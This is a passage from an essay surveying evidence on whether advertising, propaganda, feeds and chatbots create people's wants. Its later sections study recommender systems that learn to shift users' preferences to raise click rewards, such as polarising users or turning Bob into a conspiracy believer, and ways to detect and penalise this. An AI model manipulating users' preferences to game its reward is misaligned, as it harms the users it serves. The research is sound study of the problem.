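In the social-origin version of the objection, a want does not count if society produced it. None of the tests supports this. The woman who runs because her friends run is probably glad that she wants to, would not mind learning where the want came from, and had every chance to think it over. Lukes, who worried more than most about socially produced wants, agreed that much of what people rightly value comes from their upbringing. A strict bypass test would rule out wants formed in early childhood, but it would also rule out a person's love for her parents.

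The manufacture version is about causes, so ownership matters less to it than one might expect. An advertised want for cola sells cola whether or not the want is the drinker's own. Ownership becomes important when someone can set other people's wants at will and rule them that way. The endorsement test would not expose a ruler who could also make people approve of the wants he gave them. The history test would expose him only if people could find out how he had shaped their wants and could still judge this for themselves. The bypass test would detect hypnosis and brainwashing, but it could miss a plain lie, because a lie can work through a person's judgement. A shoe company might, for example, falsely tell a runner that last year's pair will hurt her knees.

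The tests help most with the yardstick version, which holds that satisfying a want the system created does not show that people are better off. Endorsement does little to answer it, because the system may have created the approval as well. Acceptance of a want's history is better evidence, and researchers could test for it by telling people how they came by a want and seeing whether they keep it. People would still judge by learned standards, but not necessarily ones learned from the seller. The bypass test can show that a want deserves suspicion, but not whether satisfying it does any good. Samantha is better off for a want that a hypnotist planted, while another woman may take up smoking after careful thought and regret it for the rest of her life.

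People can also be satisfied because they have stopped hoping for more, which is the problem of adaptive preferences. Elster considered the possibility that the Industrial Revolution made people in Britain less satisfied because their wants grew faster than their means. If only satisfaction counted, that would make it a change for the worse. Elster rejected this conclusion because wanting more could also mean that people were no longer resigned to what they had. He thought that if satisfaction were all that mattered, society could solve its problems by handing out tranquillisers.

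## Measuring what advertising and propaganda do, 2000s to early 2020s

Galbraith and Solow had argued about the power of advertising with almost no measurements of it. The effect of advertising is hard to measure because sellers do not advertise at random. A soup maker may advertise most in winter, when people would buy more soup anyway, so its sales and advertising rise together even if the advertisements have no effect. From the 2000s, researchers got around this with scanner records from shops, experiments on real voters and some accidents of history. They mostly found small effects from one more advertisement or campaign visit, and often larger effects from a change in what people lived with every day.

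### Television advertising for 288 brands

The broadest evidence on everyday goods comes from Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman's *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021). They were able to match 288 of the 500 best-selling brands in American supermarkets, drugstores and similar shops to records of television advertising. They then compared weekly sales in 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014 with the number of households in each local television market that saw each brand's advertisements.

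To deal with the soup maker's problem, the researchers compared each store with itself over time and adjusted for season and national trends. Much of the remaining variation in advertising was close to accidental. Companies buy as much as 80% of television time well in advance, and stations sell leftover slots cheaply in bundles. So a brand's ads may run more often in one city than another in a given week for reasons unrelated to demand. The researchers also compared neighboring counties in different television markets and got nearly the same results.

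The researchers measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. For the typical brand it was 0.014, counting both immediate and later sales, so doubling the brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. For two thirds of the brands, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. By comparison, a 1% price cut typically raised sales by about 1.6%, although it costs a firm much more than a 1% rise in advertising.

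Earlier estimates had been higher. Surveys of published studies gave averages above 0.15, while experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied the advertisements each household received by cable gave 0.05 for established products. Before Shapiro and colleagues controlled for place, season and trend, their own typical estimate was about 0.030, twice the final figure. A firm that looks only at its raw sales can easily credit its advertisements with purchases people would have made anyway.

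The advertisements also usually cost more than they brought in. If a manufacturer keeps 30% of the retail price after production costs, the typical brand earned back about 12 cents in profit for each dollar it spent on advertising in a given week. More than 80% of brands lost money on that week's advertising, with their spending in other weeks unchanged. Over the whole schedule, compared with never advertising, the typical brand earned back about 43 cents per dollar, and about a third of brands came out ahead. These overall figures are uncertain, and for 58% of brands the data did not show whether advertising was profitable overall.

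Galbraith's main evidence that advertising creates wants was that firms spend heavily on it, but firms may do so by mistake. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may start with too much faith in advertising, misread their sales figures, or fear for their jobs if their campaigns prove unprofitable.

Solow's claim that advertising mostly switches buyers between brands is harder to judge from these data. If advertising only switched buyers, a brand should lose sales when its main rival advertises more. Some brands did lose sales, but others gained, and the typical effect was close to zero. An advertisement for one cola may take customers from another, but it may also remind people that they like cola, which could raise sales of both.

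Nearly all the brands were established. An advertisement that tells people about a new product may have a far larger effect than another reminder of a soft drink they have known since childhood.

### Brand habits that survive a move

People in different parts of the United States favour different brands of the same everyday goods. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) studied people who had moved between states to measure how much of this difference comes from past experience. A newcomer faces the same shops, prices and advertisements as her new neighbours, so if she otherwise resembles them, any difference in what she buys comes from where she lived before.

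About 60% of the difference disappeared soon after a move. The other 40% took more than twenty years to halve. Suppose a coffee brand has 70% of the market in a woman's old state and 30% in her new one. She would choose it about 46% of the time soon after moving, and still at least 38% of the time twenty years later. Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded that past experience accounts for 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares, and that such habits give established brands a lasting advantage over new ones.

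In the television study, an extra week of advertisements hardly affects sales of a familiar brand, while the study of movers finds that years of living where a brand is popular can affect a person's purchases for decades. The study of movers does not show what formed the habit, which may have been old advertising, what a person's parents bought or the brand that local shops stocked first. It therefore supports the view that wants come from society more than the view that sellers can create them on demand. It also concerns only the choice of brand, and a person who stays loyal to one coffee for thirty years might have drunk just as much of another.

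### Whether advertising makes people buy and work more

Galbraith's strongest claim was that advertising as a whole keeps people wanting more goods, and therefore working to pay for them. Comparing the sales of individual brands cannot test this, because if all advertising made Americans keener on shopping, the effect would already be present in every store's sales.

Molinari and Turino, in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, approached the question with a model of the whole American economy, which they fitted to quarterly data from 1976 to 2006. In the model, an advertisement makes a household less satisfied with the amount of a product it already consumes, so the household wants more. Rival advertisements can cancel this out to some degree, which the model represents by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. When all firms advertise equally,

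net push on demand = (1 − γ) × push from a firm's own advertising

If γ is 1, advertising only helps firms compete for customers and adds nothing to total demand, while if γ is 0, each firm's advertising adds its full effect to total demand. Molinari and Turino estimated γ at 0.59, with a 90% range from 0.35 to 0.82, so roughly 40% of advertising's effect remains after competition between firms cancels out the rest.

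The table compares the American economy in the model with the same economy without advertising. The second column uses the estimated γ, and the third shows the results if rival advertisements cancel out completely. The brackets give 90% ranges.

| Long-run effect of advertising | Partial cancelling (γ = 0.59) | Complete cancelling (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | +6.8% (0.4% to 17.3%) | −1.6% (−2.8% to −0.4%) |
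| Hours worked | +11.0% (1.6% to 25.3%) | +1.0% (0.3% to 1.8%) |
| Hourly wage | −2.5% (−6.3% to −0.3%) | No change |

If advertisements only partly cancel each other out, people work more to buy more, and the extra labour lowers wages. If they cancel out completely, total demand does not rise, but the country still employs people to make them, so there is slightly less to consume.

Molinari and Turino also found that advertising leaves households worse off, because the extra work outweighs the extra goods. Building on Dixit and Norman's method, they judged this by people's tastes both with and without advertising. The long-run loss is equivalent to 5.3% of consumption when judged by the tastes people would have without advertising, but only 1.2%, and much less certain, when judged by the tastes they have with it.

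The two economists note that their results agree with Galbraith, but some of the agreement comes from their assumptions. They assumed that advertising works by making people discontented, so the model could not have shown that it mainly informs them. They also inferred the strength of advertising from how much firms spend on it. Assuming that firms advertise only as long as it is profitable, they chose a strength at which firms in the model would spend about 2.9% of GDP on advertising, as real firms did. Shapiro and colleagues found that most of the brands they studied spent well beyond the point where advertising stops being profitable. If other firms do the same, the model overstates the power of advertising and therefore its effects on spending and work.

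A simpler method is to track total advertising and total consumption over time. Marattin (2008), in *The Impact of Advertising on Aggregate Consumption*, did this for Italy from 1980 to 2000. A 1% rise in advertising went with a rise in consumption of 0.034% in the short term and 0.16% in the long term. The long-term figure is suspicious because it is more than ten times the typical effect on a single American brand. The effect on total consumption should be smaller than the effect on one brand, since some of what a brand gains from advertising should come from its rivals.

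Firms may advertise more because people are spending more. Molinari and Turino show that advertising in the United States rises and falls with GDP, with swings more than twice as large. They describe earlier American studies of this kind as inconclusive, with some signs of influence in both directions. Galbraith's claim about work and spending may therefore be true, and the effect may be large, but nobody has yet measured it well.

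### Campaign contact in American elections

Schumpeter expected voters to be easier to manipulate than shoppers, because voters cannot try out a policy the way shoppers can try a cigarette. Political scientists can study this with field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts some voters and leaves out others chosen at random.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing studies with nine new ones. In the existing studies, letters, telephone calls, visits and advertisements in the last two months before a general election raised support for the candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (margin of error −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter for every 800 contacted.

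Few of those studies had measured personal conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In their experiments, voters first answered an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then had a persuasive conversation with some of them and an unrelated conversation with others, and both groups answered later surveys. When Kalla and Broockman combined the new results with the old ones, personal contact close to an election had an average effect of 0.58 points, again too small to distinguish from zero.

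The canvassers were evidently good at their work. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, one conversation with them raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Campaigns also had an average effect of 3.2 points on ballot measures, where voters decide on a proposal directly, and 4.5 points in primaries, though the estimate for primaries is very uncertain. Voters in these contests had no party labels on the ballot to guide their choice.

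The effect of campaign messages also depended on timing. In one experiment long before an election, television advertisements for the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, immediately shifted support by about 5 points, but the effect disappeared within a week. In another study, campaign letters persuaded people months before the vote, but the effect faded, and the same letters had no clear effect when the campaign sent them again near election day.

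Kalla and Broockman think that by then most voters have heard what they care to know from the news and infer the rest from the party label. On this account, a voter who has supported one party for years learns little from a leaflet about its opponent's plan for schools. The exceptions also fit this explanation. Campaigns had some success when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and they worked hard to find voters who did not know about those positions.

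Kalla and Broockman argue that their results cannot be explained by powerful campaigns canceling each other out, because opponents did not know who was in the experiment and so could not answer each persuasive visit with one of their own. They also found that the great majority of voters in the elections they studied had received no other persuasive visit at home. However, rival messages still reached everyone through the news and television, which may be why one more conversation changed so little.

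Later work has mostly agreed. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reported 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement shifted people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect varied little with the advertisement, the sponsor or the viewer.

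These findings do not show that voters arrived at their preferences independently. A man may ignore every leaflet because his parents, workmates and church made him a firm Republican decades ago. The stronger the earlier influence, the less effect a leaflet in October will have. Kalla and Broockman also did not test whether the effects of many contacts add up over a campaign, or what happens when a candidate's positions or the news coverage change.

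### One more message and the whole environment

Advertising experiments usually compare people who saw an extra advertisement with people in the same society who did not, so they measure the effect of one more message. The effect of the whole environment is how much a society would differ if its advertising, news, schools and customs were different. A small effect from one more message does not show that the whole environment has a small effect.

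One reason is that the first messages may do most of the work. Shapiro and colleagues used a formula that can be written as

sales = sales without advertising × (1 + accumulated advertising)^elasticity

The typical brand in their data reached about 35 viewings per 100 households each week. They assumed that last week's advertising counts 90% as much as this week's, the week before that 81%, and so on, so the brand's accumulated advertising comes to about 354. With the typical elasticity of 0.014, the brand sells about 9% more than it would if it had never advertised. Doubling the advertising would raise sales by only another 1%.

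The 9% is much less certain than the 1%. After the researchers' adjustments, the accumulated advertising of the typical brand varied by only about 3% of its average, so they had almost no evidence of what happens when advertising stops altogether. The 9% therefore depends on the particular curve assumed in the formula. The true effect of having no advertising could be larger or smaller, and more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

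A second reason is that both groups in an experiment grew up in the same environment. Suppose fifty years of car advertisements have persuaded nearly everyone that an adult without a car is a failure. An experimenter who shows one more car advertisement to one group will find almost no difference between the two, because both already believe this. People also pass on what they learn to friends and children who never saw the original message, and an experiment that lasts a few weeks misses most of that.

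If rival campaigns cancel out, as Solow thought many do, adding up individual sellers' gains would instead greatly overstate the effect of advertising as a whole. To learn what an environment does, researchers need to compare environments that differ as a whole, or at least in some large part.

### Radio before and after the Nazis took power

Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places in early 1930s Germany with good and poor radio reception, which depended on the location of transmitters and on the terrain. From the end of the 1920s, government-controlled radio broadcast political news that favoured the democratic government, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could hear it.

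After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, radio stations began to campaign for the Nazis. Radio had previously hurt the party, but by the election of 5 March it was helping. Over the following years it also helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

The effect changed direction when control of radio changed, so it is hard to attribute to a lasting difference between places with and without good reception. The election of March 1933 was far from free, because the Nazis were arresting and beating their opponents. That violence could distort the comparison if it was worse where reception was good, but not if it was equally bad everywhere. Either way, the violence makes it harder to know whether radio changed what people wanted or whether they learned from broadcasts which side was now safe to support.

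Antisemitic broadcasts on Nazi-controlled radio were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. Even after the government had silenced nearly every rival, what listeners already believed affected the result, and radio managers did not produce whatever wants they liked.

### East Germans after communism

Germany was divided long enough to show how a whole political and economic system can affect what people want. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used a survey of German households from 1997 and 2002 in which people said whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for financial security in unemployment, sickness and old age. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as income. The gap was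 widest among older people, whose East German members had lived under communism longest.

The gap was also closing, and the two economists calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations. They attributed about two thirds of the change to people revising their views and the rest to younger people replacing older ones. So even a system that had run the schools, the newspapers and most jobs for forty years had not shaped people's views permanently.

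The survey cannot show how communism had this effect. Schools taught its principles, but people may also have grown used to relying on the state without believing any propaganda. Communism also left the East poorer, which gave people there a practical reason to want more state support, though Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought this explained the smaller part of the gap.

A more serious problem is that the two populations differed for other reasons. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, showed that the areas on either side of the later border already differed on many social and economic measures before the Second World War. A fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who fled were not typical. Some of the gap that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found may therefore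 predate communism or reflect who stayed. These differences less easily explain why the gap narrowed once both halves of the country had the same system.

### Soap operas and births in Brazil

Brazilian television changed how people lived, although as far as anyone knows, nobody planned it. From the 1960s, the network Rede Globo gradually spread across the country and came to dominate the production of novelas, soap operas that people of all classes watched in the evening. Their heroines had unusually small families. In the novelas that La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) examined for *Soap Operas and Fertility*, most of the main female characters under 50 had no children, and most of the others had one.

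Because Globo reached different areas in different years, the researchers could compare births before and after its arrival with births in areas that did not yet receive it. In a given year, a woman whose area received Globo was about half a percentage point less likely to give birth, a reduction of roughly 5%. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in their middle or late childbearing years, which suggests that many were deciding to stop having children rather than put off the first.

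Globo might have arrived just as an area was modernising in other ways, so the researchers also looked at the names people gave their babies. In areas that received the network, the year's most popular names were much more likely to include those of current novela characters, so parents were clearly paying attention to the programmes. This is indirect evidence about family size, but it makes it less likely that the effect came from new roads and schools that happened to arrive at the same time as television.

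The average Brazilian woman had nearly six children in 1970 and about three in 1991. A reduction of 5% explains only a small part of that fall, and urbanization, schooling and contraception probably mattered far more. But even a small change in a decision as important as having a child is more striking than a change in which coffee people buy. The novelas made small families look normal, or even glamorous, without anyone having to argue for them on screen. Brazil had no official policy of reducing births.

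### Testing the pattern

The studies suggest, with some exceptions, that a single message among many rivals has little effect, while long exposure to an uncontested environment can have much more. The effect of German radio reversed in about five weeks, so long exposure is not always necessary if one side controls the medium. The Brazilian effect was modest although a single network dominated evening television for years. Forty years of communist rule did not stop East Germans from demonstrating against their government in 1989.

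These effects are also hard to compare because votes, choices of coffee brand and births have no common scale. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a historical study if it finds a strong effect. When Kalla and Broockman asked colleagues about unpublished experiments, they learned of at least five that had found no effect and had never been written up. Nobody knows how many past propaganda campaigns went unstudied because they had no effect.

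A better test takes similar people and changes what some of them see for longer than a single advertisement lasts. Broockman and Kalla (2022), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN for a month before the 2020 election. The viewers learned facts that Fox had covered less and changed some of their opinions, and the effect was larger than that of a typical campaign advertisement. When the payments stopped, most went back to their old viewing habits, and the changes soon largely faded.

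The repaired form of the objection requires that somebody can set other people's wants at will, and the evidence gives little support to that idea. Sellers and campaigners with rivals cannot do it, and German radio failed in some places even after its rivals had gone. But the evidence strongly supports the view that society forms wants, often by accident.

Rival news sources can also be available without having much influence. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free software to get around the government's internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news. The researchers then encouraged some students to read such news by rewarding them for a few months for answering questions about it. Those students kept reading after the rewards ended, and their knowledge and political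 attitudes changed substantially. Censorship had worked partly by leaving students with little desire to look for foreign news.

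## Recommendation systems that can gain by changing their users, 2019 to 2026

An advertiser who wants to change people's tastes has to plan a campaign and pay for it. A recommendation system, the software that chooses what each user sees on a site like YouTube or X, could change tastes without anyone deciding that it should. Its makers usually score it by clicks, likes or viewing time, and an automatic procedure adjusts the software in whatever way raises the score. The score will rise if the software gets better at predicting what people already like, but also if it changes people so that they are easier to predict or please, and a count of clicks does not distinguish the two. In the manufacture version of the objection, a seller creates wants on purpose, but a recommendation system could create wants that nobody at the company had thought of.

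### One click now or more clicks later

Suppose a woman visits a video site twice, and the software offers her one video each time. At first, she would click on 50% of gardening videos and 30% of political ones. But being offered one political video, even if she doesn't click on it, makes her more interested in politics, and she would then click on 80% of political videos. Her interest in gardening stays the same.

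| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Gardening | Politics | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Politics | Gardening | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Politics | Politics | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

Software that counts only the next click offers the user gardening on both visits, which suits her original taste. Software that counts clicks over both visits offers her politics each time, because it gives up 0.2 of a click on the first visit but gains 0.3 on the second. Neither program contains any instruction about her tastes.

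Counting clicks over more visits also makes smaller changes worthwhile. If the first political video raised her click rate to only 60%, the change would reduce total clicks over two visits, leave them unchanged over three and increase them over four or more.

The score is the same whether she has acquired a new want or has always enjoyed political argument but had never come across a good programme. In the second case, the software has given her useful information.

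### From Russell's claim to the first simulations

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that software built to win clicks does best by making its users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He wrote as if such software had already changed its users in this way, and counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

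The incentive exists in principle, but that does not show that any system had changed its users because of it. Changing someone's politics is slow and uncertain, while showing her more of what she already likes brings clicks at once. A system might get nearly all its gains from users' existing tastes.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when software would learn to act on an incentive to change its users. They pointed out that a site can also make its users more predictable by driving some away. For example, inflammatory stories may please readers with extreme views and put off moderates, which makes the average reader more extreme without changing anyone's mind.

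Software that learns only from immediate results should miss the benefit of changing its users, because that benefit comes later. Krueger and his colleagues found that this protection can fail when engineers add a second layer of learning. They trained many copies of a program at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. A program that happens to change its surroundings in a way that helps it later will score well and get copied, even though each copy still learns only from immediate results.

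The first test was a simple game in which one of the two moves lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. Ordinary programs that learned from immediate results almost never settled on that move, but they often did when the second layer and many copies were added.

The researchers then simulated a small news site. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users returned more often when the top article interested them more. Over 20 runs, the second layer made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so the finding concerns only the extra drift. It suggests that a company could change its users more by altering only how it tunes its software, while keeping the same score.

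Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied software that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They defined user tampering by comparing this software with a hypothetical copy trained in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users later liked. By this definition, the software is exploiting its effect on users if the two would ever make different recommendations, regardless of anyone's intentions.

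In their simulation, the software made 30 recommendations to one of five invented users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article each time. A strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Each right-wing article she was shown made her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to 75%. The software learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side she was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on. It then went back to left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often. It exploited its effect on every user except the centrist.

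Nobody had designed the software to polarise people, but the strategy gained clicks only because the researchers assumed that seeing opposing views hardens people's own. They took this assumption from studies of social media, and it is not always true. The Fox News viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN moderated some of their opinions, and the same strategy could lose clicks with users like them.

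A company could try to catch such effects before releasing its software. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposed a way to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences and lower its score for departing from changes that count as safe. In simulations, this kept changes in users' preferences much closer to the safe ones. A company using the method would have to decide which changes are safe. It could check the method's predictions against real users' behaviour, but it couldn't check whether the estimates of their preferences were correct.

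### Which self the software should serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, showed how hard that last question is. Engineers usually describe a planning problem with one fixed reward function, R, which scores every step, and the software maximises

R(step 1) + R(step 2) + … + R(last step)

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The software's actions can change θ. The sum becomes

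R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step)

and someone has to decide which θ to use at each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences but turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100 by his new preferences. If the software scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, it loses 100 at the first step, recovers it at the second and is ahead from the third, so its best plan is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist. They argue that recommenders trained on long-run clicks score people this way, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

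Scoring everything by Bob's original wants would protect him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it would reward the software for keeping him one and for winning him back if he begins to doubt. This way of scoring can even make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

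Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what software should aim for when people can change.

| What the software aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfy wants at each moment | It pays to turn Bob into a believer |
| Satisfy the wants people end up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so there is even more reason to change people |
| Satisfy the wants people start with | It can lock those wants in, or lead to Derek's misery |
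| Satisfy the wants people would have had without the software | It cannot help people improve on those wants, and may still change them |
| Satisfy wants at each moment, but leave their development as it would have been without the software | Often the software may do nothing |
| Satisfy wants at the next step only | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the software is less capable |
| Satisfy one set of wants chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change people, as with Derek |
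| Act only if every state of mind a person could reach finds the result at least as good as having no software | Often the software may do nothing |

Making recommendation software look only one step ahead is not a general solution, as clickbait shows. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust in the site later. Software that counts only the next click will use such headlines, while software that looks further ahead may learn to avoid them, which was one reason YouTube experimented with longer planning.

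The last aim in the table, which sounds the safest, gives every possible self a veto. It would therefore let a boy who hates practising block an app that would teach him to love the piano. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a welcome change. If the plan led Bob to piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, it would seem like good teaching rather than something sinister. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so people have to judge what kind of change it is.

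Economists faced a similar problem when they asked whether to judge an advertisement by people's tastes before or after they saw it. They could leave the question open, but an engineer has to give the software a score to optimise, and any score puts a person's preferences at some times ahead of their preferences at others. A company that simply counts clicks, for example, prioritises the preferences people have when they click.

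In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asked whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He worried that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, but added that culture and propaganda already mould preferences in the service of existing power.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that designers should regulate how AI changes people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as fixed. They distinguish momentary wants from practical goals, identity and values, which is useful because clicks are much better evidence of momentary wants than of values. They favor changes that people endorse on reflection, but this standard has the same weakness it had in Frankfurt's theory, because a system that shapes what people want may also shape what they approve of.

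### What experiments on real feeds found

Simulations can show that a recommendation system has an incentive to change its users, but only experiments on real people can show how much feeds change them. A feed can change what people see without changing how much they use a site, and it can change both without changing what they want.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the sites less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

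*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out a limit of that study, which measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after it began. Algorithms may also change what people write, because posts that do well encourage more of the same. Users with a chronological feed would still have seen posts written for an algorithm, so the study could not measure that effect.

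In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, so some users had to turn the algorithm on and others had to turn it off. The two changes had different effects, which is another reason for caution.

Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, about 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed kept up or increased their use of X, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

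Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes among the 3,759 people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom people chose to follow. New users of the algorithm began following more accounts belonging to conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If so, the Meta study may have found no effect on attitudes because it only turned an algorithm off, after the algorithm had already changed whom people followed.

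That is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Adjusting for the known differences did not change the result. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024. For the last seven days, the researchers used a browser extension to alter some participants' feeds. The extension used a language model to find posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and either moved these posts down in a participant's feed or added more of them.

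People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, and the 2.5-degree drop could be as small as 0.2 or as large as 4.8. The researchers compare these effects to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. Northeastern University gives about 2 points in each direction for the version published in *Science* in 2025. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X. Anger and sadness also shifted while people were reading, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

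| Experiment | What people saw | How much they used the site | What they thought or felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: algorithm off | Substantially different political content | Less | No detectable change |
| X, 2023: algorithm on for seven weeks | More conservative and activist posts, less from news organisations | More | More conservative on several issues, no change in party loyalty |
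| X, 2023: algorithm off for seven weeks | More from news organisations, fewer activist posts | No clear change | No significant change |
| X, 2024: hostile posts moved for seven days | 91% fewer or 23% more hostile posts | No significant change | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |

The change in policy priorities comes closest to a change in wants, because people ranked what they thought the government should deal with first. The other opinions may depend more on beliefs. Someone who sees many posts saying that prosecutors are persecuting Trump may object to the investigations because she now believes they are unfair, even though her idea of justice hasn't changed. Lippmann thought French readers had responded to the false bulletin about Verdun in the same way.

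None of these experiments shows software changing people because it gains from the change. X's algorithm may promote conservative activists because users click on their posts or because of its owner's choices, and the effect on opinion may be a by-product. The algorithm could also hold people's attention without changing what they like. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, so they may simply have been more entertaining.

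The experiment with hostile posts offers little evidence that recommendation systems gain by changing their users. The posts changed participants' feelings but had no measurable effect on their use of the site, so there is no sign that X got more clicks from partisans who felt colder toward the other side. A larger study might find a small effect. To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, researchers would need to retrain a company's software as if its recommendations left users unchanged, and outsiders don't have the access to do that.

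### Who decides what a feed promotes

Automated influence is the use of AI to gather data about people and then steer their behaviour. Much public criticism of it concerns wrongs to individuals, such as invading their privacy, exploiting them or manipulating them. Political philosophers have also made a structural case against it, which considers all these dealings together. They argue that the more important wrong is the power a few companies gain over what everyone else sees, knows and wants. They also count harms that are tiny for each person but large in total.

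A focus on individual consent can miss how much one person's privacy depends on other people's choices. A company may be able to train software to guess users' private characteristics from data on only a fifth of them. If enough people agree to share their data and one woman refuses, the software can still make the same guesses about her from the little she cannot avoid revealing, such as her device and internet address. Her refusal gains her almost nothing. If leaving the service is not a reasonable option, it means little to say that the users who stay have consented.

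The same reasoning applies to wants. Cooling one person's feelings about the other party by two degrees is hardly a serious wrong, but whoever sets the ranking on a large site can push millions of people in the same direction, and can change that direction without telling them. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of X's feed depend on what its owner prefers. Rival advertisers and parties can at least answer one another, but on X they must all reach users through the same feed.

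A small push is still very different from setting people's wants at will, which the repaired form of the objection requires. The structural case needs only a power whose combined effect across many people is significant and which those people do not control. A shift of a few percentage points, for example, could decide a close election.

Finding a remedy is harder. Nobody can read everything on the internet, so someone has to decide how to sort it, and even a chronological feed favours people who post often. No individual has a right to one particular distribution of the power to sort, so a society has to settle it collectively, but its members would be deciding with opinions that the feeds had already helped to form. Letting each user choose her own settings avoids that problem but may achieve little. The X users who turned the algorithm off for seven weeks kept following much the same kinds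 of accounts, and their political views changed little.

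## Chatbots that advise, persuade and sell, 2022 to 2026

A chatbot writes a new message for each person in reply to what they have just said, whereas a feed selects from existing posts and videos. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have got used to asking chatbots which phone to buy or how to answer an angry sister, often before they have made up their minds. They can therefore form a want during the conversation, and whoever writes the chatbot's instructions may be able to influence it.

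A chatbot can change what people choose without changing what they want. A woman who picks a thriller because a chatbot praised it may have the same taste in books as before. Bowles counted a preference as changed only if people carry it into other situations, and hardly any researchers studying chatbots have checked whether they do.

### Selling e-books

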